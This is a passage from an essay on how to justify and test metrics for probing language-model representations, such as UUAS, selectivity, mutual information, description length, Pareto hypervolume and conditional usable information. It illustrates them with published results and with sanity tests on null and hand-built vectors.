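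Another argument is that a researcher who can choose the metric after seeing the results can usually find one that favours the preferred conclusion, whether deliberately or through self-deception. In 2020, a supporter of the structural probe could have reported DSpr alone and claimed a win in all nine languages. Even when two probes are equally good, significance tests with a 5% error rate will find a false difference on at least one of five independent metrics about 23% of the time. Real metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but it grows with each added metric.

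Requiring researchers to justify a new metric doesn't solve this by itself, because they can write the justification after seeing the results, and can also pick between two old metrics. It would help if they named the metric before looking at the test results, or else reported every metric they tried. *How High Is 0.6?* takes a similar approach to baselines. It chooses what to compare a probe score with based on the scientific question, independently of the scores, and where no single baseline is clearly right, it reports several, each including the one before.

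The best argument for the burden is about who pays for confusion.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues warn that many "ill-understood metrics" would cause confusion. The burden falls mostly on readers, each of whom has to work out what an unfamiliar score responds to. The proposer already has the data, the code and the reasons for wanting the new score, and can do this work once for everybody. This didn't happen with DSpr, and it took a second research group to find out how differently it can rank two probes.

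UUAS is familiar from parsing, but that doesn't show that it suits representations. Counting correct links makes sense for a parser because its users want correct links. Researchers who study a representation want to know what is in the vectors, and UUAS is computed only after Prim's algorithm has forced the distances into a tree. UUAS can also give substantial credit to a tree built without any grammar. Hewitt and Manning found that linking every word to the next one scores 48.9% on their English test set.

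A probe can score perfectly on a well-understood metric and still partly measure the wrong thing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) studies probes that read attitudes out of a model's representations, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Suppose one probe outputs 1 for good service and 0 for bad, and another does the same but adds 0.5 whenever the reviewer liked the food. Both have a perfect AUROC because they rank every good-service review above every bad-service one, but the second probe's output also reflects opinions of the food.

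Klein found the same thing in trained probes. In the training reviews, opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Some probes for Qwen2.5-7B were statistically tied on AUROC, but rewriting only the opinion of the food moved their "service" scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe. Researchers have understood AUROC for decades, but that didn't help them see how much the service scores depended on the opinion of the food.

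A default can also entrench a poor metric. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics preferred other methods. Chang, quoted in the NYU notes, concludes that the critics' standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. If most probing studies report UUAS, their results will tend to look consistent, and a metric that gives different results will look like the faulty one.

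Selectivity shows that a new metric can meet the burden of proof. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defined it as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task. On part-of-speech tagging, the first layer of ELMo had higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). A rule that new metrics must agree with old ones would therefore have excluded selectivity. Hewitt and Liang justified it by explaining what accuracy misses, reporting both scores, and suggesting why the two metrics rank the layers differently. The word itself may be easier to identify from the first layer, which helps probes memorise.

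Pimentel and colleagues objected that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. Selectivity thus came into use despite the default, but researchers still disputed it after a good case had been made for it.

Given the effort involved, the burden of justification seems fair, provided that it also covers old metrics put to new uses. Anyone who brings UUAS from parsing into the study of representations should explain what it is sensitive to there. Parsing researchers have already done some of that work, which leaves less to explain.

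### The circularity problem

To show that a metric detects syntax, researchers seem to need some models known to encode syntax and others known not to. But they already need a metric to tell which models are which. The models' behaviour doesn't obviously help, since a model might write grammatical sentences without storing trees in any form that a linear probe can read.

Part of this problem goes away because researchers can learn how a metric behaves without assuming anything about BERT. UUAS and DSpr are calculated from a true tree and a table of predicted distances, and anyone can make up such a table. Predictors P and Q showed how crude distances and a misplaced link affect the two metrics, and neither predictor came from a language model.

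It is harder to establish whether a high score means that the *vectors* contain a tree, because the answer also depends on the probe. The usual approach is to test the whole procedure on systems built to have a known answer. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) does this for a different kind of probe, one that feeds a model's output back into it. The probe was tested on a series of other systems with independently established answers before any language model, starting with the strictest test. That test used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules of chance. A mathematical identity gives the automaton's correct output cell by cell, so an implementation that was only close would fail. The test also used the same code that later produced the language-model results, so it could catch ordinary programming errors.

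*How High Is 0.6?* gives an example closer to ordinary probing. It probed small transformers, the same type of network as BERT, that were trained to combine the results of made-up scientific studies. Since the data came from a known formula, the best score any probe could reach was also known. When the data became noisier, the probe's $R^2$, the share of variation it predicted, fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best attainable score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between a simple baseline and that maximum before the change and 82% after it, so the lower $R^2$ did not show that the representation had got worse. Nobody could have established this as firmly on a model with unknown contents.

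The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an equivalent example from physics. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated looks circular, because the thermometer itself works by expansion. Experimenters can avoid the circularity by first checking the mercury thermometer against one that works on another principle, such as a constant-volume gas thermometer.

Success on a test case with a built-in syntax tree doesn't guarantee that a metric will work equally well on BERT, where syntax is mixed up with word meaning, position and much else. Critics of Wedgwood's pyrometer had a similar problem, because ordinary thermometers didn't work at kiln temperatures. A failure on a built case is therefore more informative than a success. If a procedure can't find a tree that was deliberately put there, there's little reason to trust it on a model whose structure is unknown.

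Klein's edits offer a way to get closer to real models. Nobody knows how much a model's vectors contain about service, but we know that rewriting the opinion of the food shouldn't change the answer, so we can use a known change in place of a known amount. The 2021 nonsense sentences worked similarly for syntax, because replacing the words didn't change the parse. Such edits are never perfectly clean. Klein had two language models check them and discarded many; on the restaurant reviews, both models accepted only 41% of the edits.

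### What would be enough

Suppose a researcher notices that about half of all links join neighbouring words and proposes scoring probes only on links that span five words or more. How much would she have to show to justify this metric?

Hall Maudslay and colleagues would want a researcher to show what her score responds to and what it adds to UUAS before she draws conclusions about any model. They don't say how convincing the case has to be, so in practice her reviewers would decide.

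If she followed Hewitt and Manning, she would begin with a claim, such as that a model's vectors encode long links as reliably as short ones. She would then need to show little more than that her score fits the claim, and a comparison of long and short links would fit this one better than a score for long links alone. To meet the standard of Lee and colleagues, she should also say beforehand how large a gap would prove her wrong.

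Pimentel and colleagues would see no need for a new score. They would ask how much information the vectors add about long links beyond what a simple control provides. The definition justifies this quantity, but the estimate is open to serious doubt. In theory, BERT's vectors hold at least as much information about parts of speech as context-free ones, yet Pimentel and colleagues got lower estimates for BERT in six of eleven languages because their data were finite and their probes imperfect. She would need enough data and a strong enough probe to rule out the same error, and long links are scarce.

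Someone who takes Chang's view would let her use the score provisionally and would check whether it gives the same ranking on another sample of sentences, or with a slightly different cut-off, such as four or six words. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018), which applies Chang's ideas to the measurement of statistical evidence, holds that vindication comes gradually and never reaches mathematical certainty. "Enough" then means enough to justify the next round of work. Klein is similarly cautious about the probes for attitudes, and holds that a study should name the other attributes that might influence a score and test for them, but that passing those tests is necessary, not sufficient, to show that the score measures what it should.

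These demands overlap a good deal, and she could meet most of them in one paper. They would differ if her score ranked two models in the opposite order from UUAS. If the metric comes first, UUAS remains the accepted measure until she can explain the disagreement. If the hypothesis comes first, there may be nothing to explain, because one model can be better at long links and the other at links in general. Pimentel and colleagues would trust neither ranking without an estimate of the information behind it. On Chang's view, the disagreement would be her most useful finding, since Regnault began his laboratory work because thermometers disagreed.

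## Deriving a metric from the claim it is meant to test

Most of the work of justifying a metric comes before there is a formula. The researcher who wants to score probes on long links has a claim in mind, that a model's vectors encode long links as reliably as short ones. Once she writes it down, she can ask what would make it false, which is a probe recovering a clearly smaller share of the long links than of the short ones. Her score therefore has to change when a probe loses long links and keeps short ones. It shouldn't change when she moves to a corpus with more long links, or when someone multiplies every vector by ten.

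It shouldn't depend on sentence length either, which is easier to overlook. A random tree over $n$ words contains any given link with probability $2/n$, which falls as sentences get longer. Long links mostly occur in long sentences, so a probe would recover fewer of them even from vectors that held no syntax at all. She can cancel this out by comparing links only within sentences of the same length:

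$$D = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{n \in N} \big( r_{\text{short}}(n) - r_{\text{long}}(n) \big)$$

Here $r_{\text{short}}(n)$ is the share of short links that the probe recovers in sentences of $n$ words, $r_{\text{long}}(n)$ is the same for long links, and $N$ is the set of lengths with enough links of both kinds. A value of $D$ well above zero is evidence against the claim, and she can decide beforehand how far above zero it must be. Her first formula scored only long links, so it would have given the same result whether the probe recovered every short link or none.

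Between 2019 and 2021, researchers proposed five metrics with arguments that roughly derived each one from the claim it was meant to test. The researchers were all dissatisfied with plain accuracy, the share of labels a probe gets right, and wanted to test whether a representation "encodes" a property such as part of speech. They disagreed about what "encodes" means, and so about which changes should affect the score.

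### Selectivity

A probe can get a word's part of speech right by reading it from the vector, or by identifying the word from the vector and outputting the tag that word usually had in training. Accuracy is the same either way, so Hewitt and Liang wanted a score that would distinguish the two.

Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the vectors and the possible answers, but a probe can do no better than memorise the words it saw in training and guess the rest. For parts of speech, they chose one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave every occurrence of the word that tag, so *run* might be a preposition throughout the corpus. For dependencies, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

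On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and a small neural network with one hidden layer tagged 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the network 92.8%, which gives selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the network's tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularize probes, slightly lowered selectivity.

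Dependencies were a harder case. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict the word that each word depends on. The simplest probe was 89.0% accurate with a selectivity of 6.6. The neural network probe was 92.3% accurate with a selectivity of −0.7, meaning it did better on the arbitrary rules than on the syntax. They concluded that the simplest probe probably can't extract some information about trees, so a researcher might sometimes prefer the less selective one.

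### A probe that selectivity ranked last

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, did without a separate probe and asked GPT-2 for the label directly. They appended the word in question to the sentence, put a learned prefix of 200 vectors in front, and took the answer from the model's probabilities for the next word. Training changed only the prefix. They compared this with a linear probe and a network probe on the trained GPT-2, and again on a copy with random weights:

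| Accuracy (%) | Prompting | Network probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, trained GPT-2 | 94.28 | 94.01 | 89.56 |
| Control task, trained GPT-2 | 74.48 | 69.58 | 48.75 |
| *Selectivity, trained GPT-2* | *19.80* | *24.43* | *40.81* |
| Parts of speech, random GPT-2 | 13.14 | 47.89 | 38.84 |
| Control task, random GPT-2 | 7.66 | 45.71 | 35.76 |

Prompting ranks worst of the three probes by selectivity, but the results on the random network suggest it is the best. A probe that learns the task by itself should have some success on random vectors. The two ordinary probes did, while prompting barely beat the 12.58% accuracy of always answering with the most common tag. Prompting was also the most accurate on the trained model.

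Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the mistaken assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone, on the grounds that no representation can contain arbitrary labels. The accuracy also depends on the vectors. When the language model's weights were random, the network probe's control accuracy fell by 24 points and prompting's by 67. Each label belongs to a word, and some vectors make it easier than others to tell which word they stand for.

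This seems right, and Hewitt and Liang came close to saying it when they attributed the difference between ELMo's layers to how easily a probe could identify the words. It's less clear that prompting deserves first place. The prefix works inside GPT-2, so random weights disrupt the probe as well as the representation, and Li and colleagues suggest something similar. With the trained weights, the prefix learned arbitrary tags for about three words in four, so it can memorise a lot even though they call the method "model-free". Selectivity is probably best read as a score for a probe and a representation together. On the random network, prompting has the highest selectivity of the three probes (5.48, against 2.18 and 3.08), though all three scores are low.

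### Mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction that selectivity relies on. For them, only the mutual information counts, however hard the probe has to work to extract it. For a tag $T$ and a representation $R$, the metric is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the vector is known. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. If we average $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag, the result can't be below $H(T \mid R)$, except through chance in the test sample. The best probe comes closest, which is why they prefer the most accurate one, whatever its size.

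To put the number in context, they subtracted the information left after a control function $c$ had removed the influence of the sentence:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

In practice, this meant comparing BERT's vector with a fastText vector for the same word. For labels such as "subject" and "object" on the links in English dependency trees, uncertainty fell from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with fastText and to 0.45 with BERT. BERT's gain over fastText was 0.55 bits, about 12% of the original uncertainty, and was the largest for this task in any of the eleven languages tested. For parts of speech, the largest gain was 0.27 bits, in Korean.

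The trouble comes from their theorem that BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The proof needs only one fact from information theory: processing data can't add information. For any function $f$, $I(T;R) \geq I(T;f(R))$. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ and nothing else, so

$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$$

Now suppose that BERT never gives two different sentences the same vectors. This is a mild assumption, because there are infinitely many more possible vectors than sentences. Then a function exists that takes the vectors back to the sentence. Nobody needs to know how to compute it, since the inequality holds for every function, and applying it to this one gives

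$$I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \geq I\big(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

Each side is at least as large as the other, so they are equal. Under the same assumption, even a single word's vector identifies the whole sentence, so the result holds for that vector too.

The second step in the derivation for long links was to say what would make the claim false. Nothing could falsify the claim that BERT's vectors contain as much information about syntax as the text, because it is true before anyone runs an experiment. It would be just as true of an untrained network that gave each sentence a different vector. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that probing makes sense as a way of studying representations. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, concluded instead that mutual information was the wrong thing to estimate. They imagine replacing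 each sentence with a unique number. The numbers carry the same information as BERT's vectors but are far less useful, because a probe would still have to do all the work of finding the syntax. A metric that reflects this difference has to limit what the probe can do, and the later proposals differ mainly in how they set the limit.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to show that selectivity and gain come to the same thing. They write a probe's expected loss as

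$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}$$

where KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits well, and they take this as support for Hewitt and Liang's distinction. It's weaker support than it looks. KL is never negative, so a better probe can only bring the loss down to the level that the information allows. A low loss does show that the information is there, and it's a high loss that could have two causes.

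Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that selectivity and gain have nearly the same error when both are measured by loss. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. This isn't true of Hewitt and Liang's control task, because the word determines the label and the vector identifies the word. Zhu and Rudzicz then scored more than 10,000 probe configurations both ways and report that the two criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call these correlations high because they are similar to those between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the *same* criterion, but those range from 0.06 to 0.18. The more natural conclusion is that hardly any of these scores rank the probes alike, and that switching from accuracy to loss can matter as much as switching the control.

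### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, noted that earlier researchers had to shrink the probe or its training data by hand until accuracy differed clearly between real and arbitrary labels, or between trained and untrained models. Both methods limit effort, so Voita and Titov included effort in the score. On their account, vectors encode a property to the extent that a simple rule can predict the property from the vectors.

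They describe the metric through two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the vectors, only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability $p$, sending that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is almost nothing when the probe is confident and right. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so its cost has to count too. The *variational code* charges for it openly:

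$$L^{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\Big[\sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}\Big]$$

The prior $\pi$ is a distribution over the probe's weights $\theta$ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\rho$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length of the probe, which grows as training moves the weights away from the prior. The second is the code length of the labels $y_i$ given the vectors $x_i$.

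The *online code* never sends the probe. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to send the next block more cheaply, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

$K$ is the number of possible labels, and block $i$ ends at word $t_i$. Suppose there are 16 words, two possible tags, and blocks of 2, 2, 4 and 8 words. With one representation, the probe gives the right tag a probability of 0.9 as soon as it has seen the first block. The total is 2 bits plus 14 times 0.15, or 4.1 bits. With another, the probe guesses until it has seen eight words, then reaches 0.9. The total is 8 bits plus 8 times 0.15, or 9.2 bits. The final probes are equally good, so the totals differ only because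 the first probe needed fewer words to reach 0.9.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's real and control tasks, using a network probe known for its low selectivity. Layer 0 represents each word without its context. Each cell gives the real task first, then the control task, with code lengths in kilobits:

| | Accuracy (%) | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
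| Layer 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

Encoding the real tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. The layer 0 results are the most informative. Accuracy there is higher for the arbitrary tags than for the real ones, but both codes need at least 60% more bits for the arbitrary tags. Training with the variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. At layer 0, it reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the arbitrary ones.

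Code length was also more stable than accuracy. In eight of ten probe settings at layer 0, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary tags, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 against 97.48), while the order of the code lengths didn't change. The shorter codes for real tags are good evidence for the metric, since real tags ought to look more regular than arbitrary ones whatever one believes about ELMo.

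In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that the result depends on the prior. Someone can make a particular probe look simple by choosing a prior that lets its weights be sent in few bits. The online code has no explicit prior, but Alice and Bob still have to agree on a network, a training procedure and a random seed, and a different choice could change the total code length.

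The two codes usually agree, but they disagreed on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code gave 56.8 kilobits for ELMo's second layer and 54.3 for a version of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors. The online code reversed the order, giving 55 for ELMo's second layer and 65 for the random version.

### Pareto hypervolume

Pimentel, Williams and Cotterell worked on both the mutual-information paper and *Pareto Probing*, which appeared in the same year. *Pareto Probing* drops the rule that the best probe is the most accurate one. It accepts that we learn only about the sentence from accuracy alone, but adds that simplicity alone is no better. A very simple probe can use little more than the identity of the word, so judging by simplicity favours a "one-hot" representation, which only identifies the word. The paper proposes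 considering accuracy and complexity together. One representation then encodes a property better than another if its probes are more accurate at every level of complexity.

A probe is *Pareto optimal* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes form a frontier, and the *Pareto hypervolume* is the area under it. With complexity scaled to run from 0 to 1, we can write it as

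$$\text{PH} = \int_0^1 \max\{\text{accuracy}(q) : \text{complexity}(q) \leq c\}\, dc$$

where $q$ ranges over the trained probes. Take three probes with complexities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and accuracies of 60%, 80% and 85%. The area is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.85, or 0.585. A fourth probe with complexity 0.6 and accuracy 70% would add nothing, because the second is simpler and more accurate. Two frontiers can cross and still enclose the same area, so the paper recommends showing the curves along with the number.

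*Pareto Probing* tries several measures of complexity. For linear probes, it uses the rank of the probe's matrix and the *nuclear norm* (the sum of its singular values, roughly a measure of the matrix's overall size). For networks, it shuffles the labels of the training data and measures how many of them the probe can memorise.

With the nuclear norm, the results for parts of speech were odd. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors between them beat BERT at every level of complexity. Neither kind of vector changes with the sentence, and BERT's vectors are supposed to be better precisely because they do. The hypervolumes show how far this depended on the measure of complexity. Each cell gives BERT first, then fastText:

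| | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, nuclear norm | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Parts of speech, rank | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.76 |
| Parts of speech, shuffled labels | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.69 |
| Parsing, shuffled labels | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.40 | 0.51 / 0.38 | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

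FastText is ahead in three languages with the nuclear norm but in only one with rank. One possible reason is the scale of the vectors. If we multiply every vector by ten, a probe matrix with entries one tenth as large gives the same predictions. Its rank is unchanged, but its nuclear norm falls to a tenth, so the probe counts as much simpler even though the representation contains no new information. A list of changes that the score must ignore would have included rescaling.

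*Pareto Probing* attributes the problem to the task instead. A lookup table that gives each word its most frequent tag from the training data, without using any vectors, is right for 72% to 87% of words, depending on the language. That leaves little for context to add. The paper therefore turns to parsing, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on. The probe is a standard parser without the component that normally passes information between words, so the vectors have to supply the context. On this task, BERT leads clearly in Basque, English and Finnish and more narrowly in Turkish. FastText is still slightly ahead in Marathi, whose treebank has only about 3,000 words of training data.

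Replacing a task after it has given an unwelcome result is risky. If we accept a result only when BERT wins, the experiment can't test whether BERT encodes more syntax. The lookup table is a better reason to replace tagging, because it shows that the task is too easy regardless of how BERT does. But parsing tests a different claim. The results on whether BERT encodes more about parts of speech than fastText were mixed, and a clear parsing result doesn't change that. The parsing experiment also measures accuracy by attachment score, so anyone who doubts that this is the right way to score a tree will also doubt the hypervolume built on it.

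### Conditional usable information

The fifth metric addresses a problem with baseline comparisons. Researchers often report how much better a probe does on BERT's vectors than on context-free ones, and Pimentel and colleagues' gain is also a difference of this kind. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues noticed that subtracting the baseline can hide what context contributes.

Suppose there are four equally common tags, so a tag carries 2 bits of uncertainty. For 90% of words, the word determines the tag, and each of the remaining 10% is equally likely to have either of two tags. Knowing the word then leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty on average. Suppose also that a representation gives the correct tag for the ambiguous words and is blank for all the others. By itself it leaves 1.8 bits, so its gain over the word-only baseline is 0.1 − 1.8 = −1.7 bits, which makes it look far worse than the baseline.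 But a probe that has both the word and the representation gets every tag right, because the representation supplies the 0.1 bits that the word leaves open.

Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the baseline to both probes. One gets the baseline $B$ joined to the representation $\phi$, the other gets $B$ joined to a row of zeros, and the metric is the difference between them. In the example, that is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1 bits. To say what the difference measures, they extend a theory of usable information that Xu and colleagues had proposed in 2020. It replaces ordinary uncertainty with the uncertainty left to the best probe in a chosen family $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes:

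$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[r](y)\big]$$

$$I_\mathcal{V}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid B) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid B, \phi)$$

The theorem about sentences no longer applies, because its proof relied on a function that turns vectors back into text, and no linear probe can do that. The claim is now that a linear probe can get more information about the tag from these vectors than from the word alone, and an experiment can show this to be false. If $\mathcal{V}$ contained every possible function, the quantity would become ordinary mutual information and the theorem would apply again.

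On RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, the ordinary comparison with context-free vectors suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. The conditional version showed that most of what faded was information the word alone provides, while the information that context adds stayed available much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

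The estimates carry some error. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional value was 0.17 bits and the ordinary difference was 0.18, although in theory the conditional value can't be lower, since a probe can always do without the extra input.

The main weakness is the choice of the family $\mathcal{V}$. Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes throughout and deliberately avoided saying which family is correct. They regard the family as a hypothesis about how the model stores the property, much as the structural probe was a hypothesis about distances. That's reasonable, but a low value could then mean either that the representation is poor or that the hypothesis is wrong. Unlike the online code, the metric also doesn't measure how many examples the probe needs.

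### Information gained from layer to layer

Several of these metrics bear on a question that Hewitt and Liang left open, which of ELMo's two contextual layers better represents parts of speech:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe (%) | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Online code (kilobits, lower is better) | 96 | 115 | 1 |
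| Difference from layer 0 (bits) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Conditional on layer 0 (bits) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 |

The last two rows come from another corpus with a coarser set of tags, so only comparisons within a row are safe. Only selectivity ranks layer 2 above layer 1, and the conditional row suggests why. Both probes in that row are given the word, so it no longer matters how easily they could identify it from the layer. The gap between the layers halves, but layer 1 stays ahead. Selectivity is probably higher for layer 2 because words are harder to identify there, rather than because the layer holds more information about parts of speech.

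Researchers can also ask what each layer adds to the one before it. Subtracting one layer's score from the next is a poor way to find out, because a layer can add something and lose something else at the same time. ELMo's second layer comes out at −0.04 bits for parts of speech and −0.18 for dependency labels, and neither number shows whether it contributed anything new. The conditional metric can separate the two if the baseline contains the earlier layers. With $\phi_0$ to $\phi_L$ for the layers, the gains even add up:

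$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} I_\mathcal{V}(\phi_l \to Y \mid \phi_0, \dots, \phi_{l-1}) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \phi_0) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \phi_0, \dots, \phi_L)$$

The gains add up by definition, since each term cancels part of the next. In theory no gain can be negative, though the estimates can be. The probe's input grows with every layer, so the later terms need more data. Conditioning only on the previous layer needs less data, but then the gains may not add up, and information that disappears in one layer and returns in a later one counts twice. Ordinary mutual information would be useless here, because every later layer adds exactly zero if the first contextual layer already identifies the sentence.

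### Use in 2025 and 2026

Description length has the clearest record of recent use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes its implementation of a description-length probe, explains both codes and credits Voita and Titov. Almost the same passage appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), so the two probably count as one use. This record does not show that researchers have dropped the other four. At least the idea behind gain over a control is still current, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) also judges a probe's score by how far it rises above a simple baseline.

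## Finding out what a metric responds to

The researcher who wants to compare long and short links now has a claim and a formula derived from it, but doesn't yet know how the formula behaves. She can find out by scoring cases where she already knows what to expect: vectors that hold no syntax, vectors in which she has planted a syntax tree, and correct answers that she has gradually corrupted. She can also change things unrelated to syntax and vary the amount of data. Most of these tests need no trained language model, so when one of those goes wrong, the fault lies with the probe or the metric.

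### Vectors that contain nothing

A *null encoder* ignores the sentence and returns random numbers. A probe trained on these numbers should do no better than chance. If it scores well above chance, the metric is responding to something other than structure.

Random trees score above zero on UUAS, and they score higher on shorter sentences, which could be mistaken for better syntax. A random tree over $n$ words contains each true link with probability $2/n$, so its expected score is 20% for sentences of ten words and 5% for sentences of 40.

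Some metrics do far worse. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested metrics for a related task, in which a representation should recover the quantities, or *factors*, that generated the data, such as the current and the resistance in a circuit. The most common metric, MCC, pairs each factor with a different number in the representation vector, choosing the pairing with the highest correlations, and averages those correlations. On vectors of uniform noise, with as many numbers as factors and only two samples per number, MCC was 0.83 when it should have been about 0. $R^2$, the share of variation that a regression explains, passed the test in every setting. A likely reason is that MCC searches for the best pairing on the same data that it scores, while Joshi and colleagues calculated $R^2$ on samples they had held back. The error clearly comes from the metric,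 since the test involves no model and MCC needs no trained probe.

Researchers often use an *untrained* network in the same role, but it isn't a null encoder, because its random weights still give different words different vectors and can mix in information about their neighbours. In Hewitt and Manning's experiments, a probe on an untrained layer reached a UUAS of 59.8.

Even a trained network can have a very low UUAS. Vigneaux and colleagues probed a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained on sentences with their words in random order. Its UUAS never rose above 0.093 at any layer, compared with 0.815 for the smaller BERT. Random trees would score about as well on sentences of 21 or 22 words. Both networks were tested with the same corpus, kind of probe and metric, so the difference must come from the models.

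### A tree put in by hand

The opposite test starts from vectors that certainly contain a tree. The arrangement in which every link has its own perpendicular direction gives a recipe for making them. Each word except the root gets its own dimension. A word has a 1 in its own dimension and in the dimension of every word above it in the tree, again leaving out the root, and a 0 everywhere else. For *The chef who ran slept*, this gives:

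| | "The" | "chef" | "who" | "ran" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **chef** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **who** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **ran** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **slept** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared distance between two words is the number of columns in which they differ. For example, *The* and *who* differ in three columns and are three links apart. If the researcher assigns dimensions by position in the sentence, the same scheme works for a whole corpus. The researcher can then scramble the dimensions with a random invertible matrix, add some irrelevant ones, and train a structural probe on the result.

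Some matrix $B$ must give perfect distances, so UUAS on new sentences should be 100%. A clearly lower score points to a problem with the training procedure or a bug in the code, which is worth ruling out before attributing a missing link to BERT.

DSpr has trouble with this test even when everything works, because a trained probe's tiny errors break the ties between pairs at the same true distance. If the order is otherwise perfect, the highest correlation over all pairs in a sentence is

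$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\sum_k (t_k^3 - t_k)}{N^3 - N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $t_k$ the number at distance $k$. For the six-word chain, this is 0.97. For a six-word sentence in which one word is linked to all the others, it is only 0.82. Computing the correlation word by word changes these values but doesn't remove the problem, and the central word of the second sentence would have no correlation at all, because its five true distances are equal. The best DSpr that a real probe can reach therefore depends on the shapes of the trees in the corpus. Two corpora with differently shaped trees could give different scores to equally good probes.

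Joshi and colleagues also ran a test of this kind, using vectors that recovered every factor perfectly. MCC and $R^2$ were close to 1, as they should be. DCI-D, which measures whether each number in the vector matters for only one factor, fell when one factor was a function of another, and it stayed lower with more data.

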